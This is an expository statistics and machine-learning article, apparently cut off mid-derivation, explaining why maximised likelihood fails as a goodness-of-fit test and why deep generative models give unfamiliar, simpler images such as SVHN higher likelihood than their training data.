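# Raw likelihood as a test of fit and as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs

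## Likelihood values and the two uses made of them

The likelihood of a set of data under a statistical model is the probability, or for continuous measurements the probability density, that the model assigns to those data. Statisticians use it mainly to estimate parameters, by choosing the values that give the observed data the highest likelihood. Some researchers have also drawn conclusions from the likelihood value itself. In particle physics, some analysts have taken a high value at the end of a fit as evidence that the fitted model describes the data well. In machine learning, some researchers take a low value on a new input as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source from the training data.

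Both uses can fail. The physicist Joel Heinrich showed in *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood*, a 2003 conference paper, that for the exponential and several other textbook distributions, the maximized likelihood carries no information about whether the data follow that distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that neural networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images.

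### Density and likelihood

A probability density is not itself a probability. Suppose a ten-centimetre wire is equally likely to snap at any point along its length. The density of the break's position is then 0.1 per centimetre, or 10 per metre. Its value depends on the unit of length and can exceed 1, which a probability cannot. Integrating the density over a region gives a probability, so the chance that the wire snaps within a given two-centimetre stretch is 0.2 in either unit. As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, the density a neural network assigns to a single image also cannot be interpreted as a probability, although its logarithm is customarily called the "log-likelihood".

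When observations are independent, the likelihood of the whole sample is the product of the values for each observation. Analysts usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For example, if ten tosses of a coin give seven heads and three tails in a definite order, and the model sets the chance of heads at p, the likelihood is p⁷(1−p)³. This is 0.00098 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum, 0.00222, at p = 0.7. The maximum likelihood estimate of p is therefore 0.7, and 0.00222 is the maximised likelihood.

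The area under the curve of these values against p is 1/1320, not 1, so the curve is not a probability distribution for p. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2024), a standard reference for particle physicists, warns that a likelihood is not a probability distribution for the parameter. To get one, an analyst must add a prior degree of belief and apply Bayes' theorem.

The absolute size of the maximised likelihood means little. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it would fall to about 10⁻²⁶⁵, though the estimate would be the same and the fit no worse. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tosses removes the effect of sample size, but the result still needs a standard of comparison.

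### Entropy, KL divergence and bits per dimension

One candidate for that standard is the entropy of the distribution that produced the data. A distribution's entropy is its average negative log-density (or log-probability) over its own samples, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. With logarithms in base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Entropy can be negative for continuous data. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.1 has an entropy of −3.32 bits.

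The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over data from the first. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The divergence from the 70% coin to a fair coin is 0.119 bits per toss.

Entropy and KL divergence together make up a model's average score. For N observations from a true distribution p\*, and a model with density p_θ, the relation is

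−(1/N) log p_θ(data) ≈ entropy of p\* + KL divergence from p\* to p_θ.

The entropy of the true distribution does not depend on the model's parameters, so maximising the likelihood also minimises the KL divergence. This justifies training models by maximum likelihood and comparing two models on the same data. But a single score does not measure fit, because it also includes the entropy. For example, a fair-coin model scores exactly 1 bit per toss on any sequence. If the coin is fair, the model is perfect and the whole score is entropy. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the same score consists of 0.881 bits of entropy and 0.119 bits of misfit. Separating the two parts requires knowing the entropy, which nobody knows in advance for photographs or particle collisions.

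For images, researchers divide the negative base-2 log-likelihood by the number of pixel values and report bits per dimension, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs of this size, and it scored 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out images, or about 10,600 bits per image. At this size, a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension changes the likelihood by a factor of about 10⁹².

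*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that a continuous density fitted to integer pixel values can reach arbitrarily high values, even on test data, by placing ever narrower spikes at the 256 permitted levels. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before fitting the model. The average log-likelihood on the noisy data then cannot exceed that of a corresponding discrete model on the original pixels. The discrete model's average negative log-likelihood is the average number of bits that lossless compression would need, so the continuous model's bits per dimension is an upper bound on a compression rate.

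A model can have a high likelihood, properly computed, and still generate mostly noise. Theis and colleagues repeat an argument by van den Oord and Dambre, who mix an excellent model with white noise so that 99% of the mixture's samples are noise. This lowers the likelihood of any image by at most a factor of 100, which is 6.64 bits, or about 0.002 bits per dimension for a small colour image. The mixture therefore scores almost exactly as well as the excellent model.

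### Neural networks with a computable likelihood

A deep generative model is a neural network trained to represent the distribution of its data. The main types differ in how closely their likelihood can be computed.

A normalizing flow maps each input invertibly to a point in a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The flow's density at the input is that distribution's density at the point, multiplied by the factor by which the map stretches volume at the input. The likelihood is exact in layered flows such as Glow. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses continuous flows, where the likelihood is exact up to the accuracy of a numerical solver.

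An autoregressive model assigns each pixel value in an image a probability conditional on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the exact likelihood of the image under the model. PixelCNN is the usual example in this literature.

A variational autoencoder generates an image from unobserved variables, so the likelihood it assigns to an image is an integral over all possible values of those variables. Researchers cannot compute this integral exactly for a large network, so they use a lower bound or a sampling estimate.

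A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to the data in steps, and its training objective gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes how to compute a likelihood that is exact up to numerical accuracy, by turning the noise removal into a deterministic differential equation, the probability-flow equation, and integrating along its path.

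Generative adversarial networks, which produce samples without an explicit density, play almost no part in the debate. Nalisnick and colleagues left them out of their experiments because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

### Testing goodness of fit

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data could plausibly have come from a model, without specifying an alternative model. The analyst needs a statistic, which is a number computed from the data, and must know how it varies from sample to sample when the model is true. The P-value is the probability, under the model, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. If the model is a fair coin and the statistic is the number of heads, seven heads in ten tosses give a P-value of 0.34, counting both seven or more heads and three or fewer, which is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Seventy heads in a hundred tosses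 give a P-value below 0.0001.

The statistic must also have power, meaning a good chance of detecting that a model is wrong, and its power depends on how the model is wrong. Over many tosses, the number of heads will usually detect a heavily biased coin, but it will never detect a machine that strictly alternates heads and tails, because such a machine produces equal numbers of each over any even number of tosses. A large P-value therefore supports a model only to the extent that the statistic has power against the errors an analyst has reason to worry about.

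When particle physicists can sort their events into bins, they can compare the count in each bin with the count the model predicts and summarise the discrepancies with Pearson's chi-squared statistic. Binning needs a great many events when each event has more than two or three measured quantities, according to lecture slides from CERN (2024), the European particle physics laboratory. Physicists then fit the individual events by maximum likelihood, which gives them a maximised likelihood but no obvious test of fit. Heinrich reported that several good textbooks by particle physicists recommended using the maximised likelihood as the test, although a statistician and four physicists had cautioned in a 1971 text that the likelihood carries little information as a test statistic. The CERN slides now list "No (unbinned)" under goodness of fit for maximum likelihood.

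A P-value for the maximised likelihood is also hard to obtain in practice. It requires the distribution of the maximised likelihood over repeated samples at the true parameter values, which the physicist does not know and is running the fit to estimate.

### Density scoring

OOD detection treats a low likelihood as a sign that the input comes from outside the training distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture or pass it to a person instead of naming it as a dish. The survey separates changes in what images show, such as a new class of object, from changes in how they look, such as a new style, and treats the first as the main concern of OOD detection. A density over pixel values can respond to either.

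In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using a density threshold to detect inputs unlike the training data. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, he noted that engineers in industry could not easily demonstrate that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and that such inputs were an important potential source of error. He applied the method to monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines. The procedure, now known as density scoring, is to fit a density to the training inputs, choose a threshold, and flag any new input whose density falls below it. A plausible reason to distrust a classifier on flagged inputs is that it was probably trained on few examples in that region.

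*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes a common way to choose the threshold: set it so that the accepted region holds a fixed share of the probability, for example 95%. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, a 95% share gives a density threshold of 0.058, and the rule flags any point more than 1.96 from the mean. Infinitely many other regions also hold 95% of the probability, including one that accepts both tails and rejects a band about 0.125 wide around the mean. Density scoring selects among these regions by accepting the points of highest density, so the peak of the distribution counts as the most normal point.

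According to Järve and colleagues, Bishop justified using a density threshold to detect novel inputs by assuming that they are uniform over some region of the input space. Within that region, the probability that an input is novel then rises steadily as the density of ordinary inputs falls, so the best decision rule is to classify an input as novel when that density is below a threshold. Suppose that ordinary inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and that 1% of all inputs are novel and uniform over an interval of length 20 centred on the Gaussian's mean. An input at the mean then has a 0.13% probability of being novel, one at distance 3 has 10%, and one at distance 4 has 79%. The argument is correct if novel inputs are uniform, but that is an assumption about inputs that, by definition, nobody has seen yet.

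Early evidence that likelihood could detect out-of-distribution inputs was encouraging but limited. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop trained a model on four classes of data, described by 16 features each, and that it successfully detected data from a fifth. They suspect that this success was a coincidence or was due partly to the small number of dimensions. By comparison, a small colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Despite these doubts, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes likelihood scoring as a central paradigm for detection with generative models.

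Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ordinary inputs that the detector accepts against the share of foreign inputs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold for acceptance varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, with ties counting half. If three ordinary images score 5, 4 and 2, and two foreign images score 3 and 1, the ordinary image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near zero means that the detector ranks the two groups almost perfectly backwards. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone who deploys a detector must still pick a threshold. Bomatter and colleagues observe that someone who has only ordinary data can fix the rate of false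 alarms but not the rate of misses.

### The two uses compared

Researchers have often treated the two uses as one. *Model-Based Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) calls the likelihood of an input under a model of normal data the preferred measure of goodness of fit in novelty detection, but rejects likelihood rankings for the data it studies, which are sets with varying numbers of points. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the connection by treating OOD detection as a goodness-of-fit test on a batch of one or more new observations, with no knowledge of the alternative distribution that might have produced them.

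The formal problem is the same, but the circumstances in which a physicist and a user of density scoring meet it are quite different.

| | Likelihood as a test of fit | Likelihood as an OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Under suspicion | The model | The input |
| Observations judged | A whole sample of events | Usually one, sometimes a small batch |
| Also used for fitting? | Yes, in the typical physics fit | No, the parameters are already fixed |
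| Rival hypothesis | None named: any other distribution | None named: any other source of inputs |

The third row matters most for the physics result. The maximised likelihood uses parameters fitted to the data under test, whereas a trained network's parameters stay fixed when a new image arrives. A fault caused by this fitting has no direct counterpart in OOD detection. Other faults may come from the density's dependence on units or from the lack of a named alternative. Those faults could carry over, because both conditions apply to both uses and the statistic is the same.

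## What the maximised likelihood says about the fitted data

Heinrich's first example is the measurement of a particle's mean lifetime. The model is an exponential distribution of decay times t, with density (1/τ)e^(−t/τ), where τ is the unknown mean lifetime. For N independent decays with sample mean t̄, the negative log-likelihood is

−ln L(τ) = N(ln τ + t̄/τ).

Its derivative with respect to τ is N(1/τ − t̄/τ²), which is zero when τ = t̄. The maximum likelihood estimate of the lifetime is therefore the average decay time, and substituting it back gives

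−ln L_max = N(1 + ln t̄).

The maximised likelihood depends only on the number of decays and their mean time. For 100 decays with a mean of 2, −ln L_max is 169.3 whether the times closely follow an exponential curve or all equal exactly 2, even though the second sample is clearly not exponential.

*A Paradox about the Distributions of Likelihood Ratios?* (Lyons, 2017) explains why the intuition behind the method is wrong. Maximum likelihood compares parameter values for a fixed data set, whereas goodness of fit compares the observed data with other data sets that might have occurred for a fixed parameter value. Finding the best τ for a sample therefore does not show whether an exponential distribution would plausibly produce that sample.

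A model's average score is the sum of the data's entropy and the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model, so a poor fit can score the same as a perfect one if the data have lower entropy. An exponential distribution with mean 2 has an entropy of 1 + ln 2 = 1.693 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). If the decay times follow this distribution, the KL divergence is zero and the score is 1.693 nats. If they are instead uniform between 0 and 4, which also gives a mean of 2, their entropy is only ln 4 = 1.386 nats, but the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the fitted exponential is 0.307 nats, so the score is again 1.693 nats.

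### Sufficiency and the Gaussian

This result depends on sufficiency, a concept introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if, once its value is known, the rest of the data carry no further information about the parameter. Equivalently, the likelihood is a product of two factors, one that depends only on the parameter and the statistic, and one that depends only on the data. For the exponential distribution, the sample mean is sufficient and the second factor is 1. This makes τ easy to estimate, but a test of fit needs details that the sample mean omits, such as how the decay times spread around it.

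The Gaussian with both parameters free behaves in the same way. Its sufficient statistics are the sample mean and the sample variance σ̂², and at the maximum

−ln L_max = (N/2)(1 + ln 2πσ̂²).

A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to 100 observations with a sample variance of 1 has a negative log-likelihood of 141.9, whether the sample is bell-shaped or has 50 observations at −1 and 50 at +1. The value does not depend on the sample mean either. Heinrich lists the scaled gamma, beta, log-normal and geometric distributions as further cases of this defect. The geometric distribution is discrete, so the defect does not depend on using densities.

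Sufficiency alone does not guarantee this outcome, because the part of the likelihood that involves only the data may vary from sample to sample. For the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, the sample mean is sufficient for the one parameter, but the likelihood also contains a factor of 1/x! for each count x. For 100 counts with a mean of 2, −ln L_max is about 170 if the counts really are Poisson and 130.7 if every count is exactly 2. The maximised likelihood does depend on the shape of the data in this case, but it is higher for the sample that does not look Poisson. Lyons gives a similar example with a Gaussian of known width. A sample with every observation at the mean is incompatible with that width but has a higher likelihood than a sample that fits.

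### A P-value near 50% for any data

The true lifetime is unknown, so the method Heinrich criticises calculates the P-value at the fitted lifetime. The physicist simulates many experiments from the fitted model, refits each, and counts how often the simulated maximised likelihood is no higher than the observed one.

In the exponential case, a lower maximised likelihood means a larger sample mean. The simulated means scatter around the fitted lifetime, which is the observed mean, so about half of them exceed it. With 100 decays the P-value is 48.7%, whatever the decay times are. The sample in which every particle decays at t = 2 therefore gets the same P-value as a genuine exponential one. Heinrich suspects that people kept using the method partly because such values look reasonable, since P-values very near 0 or 100% would have prompted someone to investigate.

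The circularity is complete only when the fitted parameters determine the maximised likelihood. Kinoshita, in *Evaluating Quality of Fit in Unbinned Maximum Likelihood Fitting*, calls this a special case and gives the example of a density on the interval from −1 to 1 for which the fitted parameters and the maximised likelihood are only partly correlated. Even in this example, part of the correlation arises regardless of how the data are distributed, and Kinoshita concludes that the maximised likelihood alone cannot test the fit.

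Heinrich did find a case without circularity, a Gaussian with known width and unknown mean. The maximised likelihood then depends only on the sample variance, whose distribution is the same for every value of the mean, so the P-value is valid. But it tests only the variance. Heinrich writes that "No" and "Maybe" are the only answers the method allows to the question of whether the data are Gaussian with that width.

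### Whether neural networks share these defects

Neither defect carries over unchanged to deep generative models. The first requires a sufficient statistic of small, fixed size. The Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem shows that, under certain regularity conditions, only distributions in the exponential family, such as the exponential and the Gaussian, have a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as the sample grows. A normalizing flow or an autoregressive network with millions of weights is generally outside this family, so its training likelihood depends on the individual images rather than on a few averages.

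The second defect arises because the test uses the same data to which the parameters were fitted. This does not happen when a trained network scores a new image. A researcher can compare the image's likelihood with those of samples from the network, and nothing in the procedure pushes the resulting P-value towards 50%.

The first defect can partly persist in a neural network. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, note that some researchers give the outputs of a variational autoencoder a single Gaussian variance and learn it from the data. At the optimum, that variance equals the average squared reconstruction error, σ̂². The reconstruction part of the training objective then averages −(D/2)(1 + ln 2πσ̂²) per image, where D is the number of pixel values. This is the same formula as for the two-parameter Gaussian, so it depends on the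 size of the reconstruction errors but not on whether they are Gaussian.

### Training likelihood without a ceiling

High capacity causes a different problem, which statisticians have long known from mixtures of Gaussians. If we fit a single Gaussian to 100 observations with mean 0 and variance 1, we can raise the likelihood by moving 1% of the probability into a second, very narrow Gaussian centred on one observation. The other 99 log-likelihoods each fall by about 0.01 nats, about 1 nat in all, but the density at the chosen observation grows in inverse proportion to the second Gaussian's width. With a width of 10⁻¹⁰ the total log-likelihood rises by at least 17 nats, and with a width of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ by at least 224. Narrowing the second Gaussian further raises the log-likelihood without limit, but doesn't make the model describe the data any better.

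Mattei and Frellsen proved that variational autoencoders with Gaussian outputs and unrestricted variances have the same problem, even when the network has a single hidden unit. Their network always outputs one particular training image as its mean. The output variance is close to 1 when the unobserved variables fall on one side of a plane and shrinks towards zero when they fall on the other. With the usual Gaussian prior, half of the probability collapses onto the training image and the other half remains spread around it, as in the two-part mixture. The likelihood goes to infinity, but the model can generate only noisy copies of that image.

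The remedy is to set a minimum variance, which puts a finite upper bound on the likelihood. Mattei and Frellsen also showed that if the network is replaced by a mixture of any number of such Gaussians, the best solution has no more components than there are training observations. Even with a minimum variance, the mixture can therefore have a separate component for every training image.

The likelihood of discrete data has an upper limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The average negative log-likelihood on the training data is lowest when the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, where it equals their entropy. If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are all different, an unrestricted discrete model fitted by maximum likelihood gives each one a probability of 1/50,000. Its negative log-likelihood is then 15.6 bits per image, or 0.005 bits per dimension, compared with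 the 3.464 bits per dimension that Glow scored on held-out images.

Fifty thousand distinct images of random noise would also score exactly 15.6 bits. With unlimited capacity, then, a version of Heinrich's first defect returns, because the maximised likelihood depends only on how many images there are and how often each is repeated.

### Memorisation in deep models

Maximum likelihood training pushes a model towards this limit. Pham (2026) explains in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that maximising the likelihood minimises the KL divergence to the training set itself, and that an unrestricted model would put all its probability on the training examples. Pham attributes generalisation to the limits that architecture, capacity and optimisation place on real models. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, describe the same paradox for diffusion models,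 where the mathematically optimal denoiser can generate only training images. In the networks they tested, the gap between reconstruction errors on training and validation images widened with longer training, larger models and smaller data sets.

How close real networks come to the limit depends heavily on the amount of data. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical spacing between real images.

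| Training images | Copies among 500 samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

A second model trained on 1,000 images produced 6 copies, and training it three times as long raised the number to 24. Wholesale copying is therefore mainly a danger when a network is large for its data set or trains for very long.

Models can memorise individual images from much larger data sets. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) scored the memorisation of a training image as its log-likelihood under models trained with it minus its log-likelihood under models trained without it. They estimated this score for variational autoencoders by repeated cross-validation. For one image of a handwritten digit, the log-likelihood was about −178 when the image was left out of training and about −97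 when it was included, which multiplies the likelihood by roughly 10³⁵. The second figure was about average for images of the same digit, while the first made the image look like an extreme outlier.

The training likelihoods of memorised images overstate the likelihoods of new images from the same source, which is a reason to set detection thresholds from held-out data. Discarding training images with low likelihoods would not remove the problem. In a model of celebrity faces, van den Burg and Williams found that more than half of the most memorised 5% of images had likelihoods within the central 90% of the range.

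Memorised images often lie where training data are sparse. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares a diffusion model to a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every training point. The bumps merge into a smooth surface where points are close together, but the bump on an isolated point remains a separate, sharp peak.

### Why held-out likelihood only ranks models

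Computing the likelihood on held-out data removes most of the advantage a model gains by copying its training data. Suppose a model fitted to 100 draws from a standard Gaussian places a narrow Gaussian on each draw, all with equal weight and a standard deviation of 0.001. Its log-density is at least 1.4 nats at every training point, compared with an average of −1.4 under a single fitted Gaussian. At a held-out point only 0.01 from the nearest training point, its log-density is about −49, so the copying is easy to detect.

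A good held-out score is more limited evidence of fit, because it still combines misfit with the unknown entropy of the true distribution. That entropy cancels when researchers compare two models on the same data. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, explain that the model with the higher score is then closer to the true distribution in KL divergence, if the difference in scores exceeds the sampling error. They recommend estimating that error from the spread of the individual log-likelihoods.

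The entropy does not cancel when there is only one model to judge. An exponential model with mean 2 has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.693 nats on a large held-out sample, whether the decay times are exponential with that mean or uniform between 0 and 4. The physicist cannot tell from this score alone that the model is inadequate for the uniform data, but would find out if someone also proposed the uniform model, which has a lower score of 1.386 nats on the same data. Likewise, the score of the best model on any image benchmark does not show whether that model is close to the true distribution or far from it.

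For continuous data, even the ranking can be wrong. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. As a simple case, suppose the data lie on a line in a plane, and a model separately describes how the points are distributed along the line and how tightly they cluster around it. As the model clusters them more tightly, its density on the line goes to infinity, at training and held-out points alike, even if its distribution along the line is badly wrong. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and Cresswell (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, proved that maximum likelihood can lead to models that capture the manifold but not the distribution on it, which they call manifold overfitting. Checking the likelihood of new data from the same manifold does not detect this problem,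 although it would detect a spike on a training point.

They propose reducing the data to fewer dimensions first and fitting the density there. A later survey, *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), argues that adding a penalty to the training objective would not be enough, because if a full-dimensional model did recover the correct distribution on a manifold, evaluating its density would be numerically unstable however the model was trained.

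### Likelihood and the quality of samples

Theis and colleagues argue that inspecting a model's samples cannot settle whether the best-ranked model is adequate, because a model can have a high likelihood and poor samples, or good samples and a low likelihood. Their mixture of an excellent model with 99% white noise has a high likelihood but generates poor samples. A lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new ones.

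Theis and colleagues then replace the white noise in the mixture with the lookup table. The mixture now copies training images 99% of the time, so nearly all its samples look real. As with the noise, this lowers held-out likelihood by at most a factor of 100 per image. Held-out likelihood therefore detects a model that can only copy, but it barely penalises one that copies 99% of the time and uses a better model for the other 1%.

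When the noise mixture has to classify a real image or fill in missing pixels, the image is overwhelming evidence for the good component, which then determines the answer. The mixture therefore classifies well even though it generates noise. Whether a high likelihood is enough depends on the task, so Theis and colleagues recommend evaluating a model directly on its intended application.

Deshpande and colleagues found a similar conflict in ordinary regression. They simulated 100 observations with a true slope of 1 and noise whose variance changed along the line, then fitted a model that wrongly assumed constant variance. The exact Bayesian analysis gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. Artificially widening the uncertainty about the parameters raised the held-out likelihood, because the wider predictions covered more of the scattered data. The version with the highest held-out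 likelihood gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher who chose it would have missed a real effect.

The lookup-table mixture is contrived, but a recent experiment shows a milder form of the same separation in trained networks. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 small photographs of faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Early in training, models trained on different faces produced increasingly similar images. Later the images diverged, and each model's began to resemble its own training faces, though hardly any met the usual criterion for a copy. The loss on held-out images was still falling at this stage. That loss bounds the KL divergence from the true distribution, so a measure closely tied to likelihood was improving as the bias toward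 the training faces grew. The standard practice of stopping at the lowest held-out loss would therefore have selected models with this bias.

A model can also come close to the best possible likelihood while missing a feature that matters. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses Gaussian data in which one direction varies more than the rest, as overall brightness might in photographs. It shows that, in high dimensions, the KL divergence per dimension is almost unaffected by whether the model has found that direction. For example, suppose the variance is 5 along one direction and 1 along every other, and a model treats them all as 1. In 3,072 dimensions, this error lowers the average log-likelihood by 1.2 nats per image, or about 0.0006 bits per dimension. That difference is too small to see in scores published to two or three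 decimal places.

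## Why simpler images score higher than the training images

In Lyons's example, a Gaussian of known width gives its highest likelihood to a sample with every observation at the mean. With 100 observations and a standard deviation of 1, that sample has a log-likelihood of −91.9, while samples drawn from the Gaussian average −141.9. This comparison involves no fitting, so the same fault can arise when a trained network scores new images.

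Lyons also compares two counting experiments. If a physicist expects 1.0 events and counts 1, the probability of that count is 0.37. If the physicist expects 100.0 and counts 100, the probability is only 0.04. Both counts agree perfectly with the prediction, but the second Poisson distribution spreads its probability over many more values.

The relation that splits a model's score into entropy and misfit covers such cases, because it holds for data from any source. If a model with density p scores data from a distribution q, then log p(x) equals log q(x) − log(q(x)/p(x)), and averaging over the data gives the identity

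average log p = −entropy(q) − KL(q, p).

Unfamiliar data pay a penalty for misfit, and they can more than recover it by having low entropy.

Suppose the model p is a standard Gaussian and the data distribution q is a Gaussian with the same mean but standard deviation s. In nats, the entropy of q is ½ ln(2πe) + ln s, and the KL divergence of q from p is ½(s² − 1) − ln s.

| Standard deviation of the data | Entropy | KL divergence | Average negative log-likelihood |
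|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.112 | 0.807 | 2.919 |
| 1 (matches the model) | 1.419 | 0 | 1.419 |
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.318 | 1.044 |
| 0.1 | −0.884 | 1.808 | 0.924 |

The KL divergence contains the term −ln s, so it grows without limit as the data narrow. The entropy contains +ln s, which cancels that term and leaves a sum of ½ ln 2π + s²/2. This sum decreases as s decreases, so narrower data always score better, even when they are too narrow to match the model.

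### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model to assign higher density to its training data than to some other data set. To test this, they trained one Glow network on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They then scored unfamiliar images of the same size, using the first network for Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and the second for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The scores are in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

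| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images from the same source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| An image of one constant shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN comes to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in likelihood. The whole histogram of SVHN scores lies to the high-likelihood side of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so outliers do not explain the gap. The SVHN images scored better throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

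The effect also appeared with other training data. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet and CIFAR-10 a modestly higher one.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, so it does not depend on the invertible design of a flow. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports results for PixelCNNs in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.12 on held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.13 on SVHN, and a model trained on FashionMNIST scored 2.78 on FashionMNIST images and 1.50 on MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 model scored 3.33 on CelebA, so it correctly ranked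 the unfamiliar faces as less likely than CIFAR-10 images.

The inversion also disappears when the data sets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. In *Likelihood Regret*, a 2020 paper on variational autoencoders, a network trained on SVHN separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.982. The same network scored only 0.213 against images of a single constant colour, which are even simpler than SVHN's house numbers.

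*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a similar order across many data sets. Constant-colour images had the highest likelihood, followed by three sets of grey images with large empty backgrounds. Two sets of colourful photographs with busy backgrounds ranked just above uniform noise, which had the lowest likelihood.

### Locating the effect inside the network

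To test whether the result was a quirk of one trained network, Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 barely changed.

They also split the flow's log-likelihood into a latent term, which is the Gaussian log-density of the mapped point, and a volume term, which accounts for how much the mapping stretches space around the input. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was clearly higher, by enough to make SVHN's total log-likelihood higher.

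This made the volume term the most likely cause. The test was a constant-volume Glow, in which the layers that normally rescale and shift part of the image can only shift it. The remaining operations stretch volume by the same amount for every input, so the volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training set. The difference had to come from the latent term, which had favoured CIFAR-10 in the ordinary Glow, so neither term is the cause in itself.

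### The second-order analysis

Nalisnick and colleagues then tried to explain the result from the averages and variances of the pixels. Their argument approximates the log-density by a quadratic around a point x₀. Averaging the quadratic over the unfamiliar data q and over the training data p\*, then subtracting, gives

average over q − average over p\* ≈ g·(μ_q − μ_p\*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)].

Here g is the gradient of the log-density at x₀ and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The μ's are the mean images and the Σ's the covariance matrices. The argument then has three steps:

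1. *Equal means.* If both data sets have the same mean image and x₀ is that image, the gradient term vanishes.
2. *Smaller variance.* If the analysis ignores correlations between pixels, the remaining term is a sum over pixels of curvature times the difference in variance. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, so every channel's difference is negative.
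3. *Negative curvature.* In the constant-volume Glow, the formula gives a curvature of −α² for each channel, where α depends on the network's weights and the latent Gaussian has variance 1.

Multiplying the negative differences by the negative curvatures gives a predicted advantage for SVHN of

½(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²),

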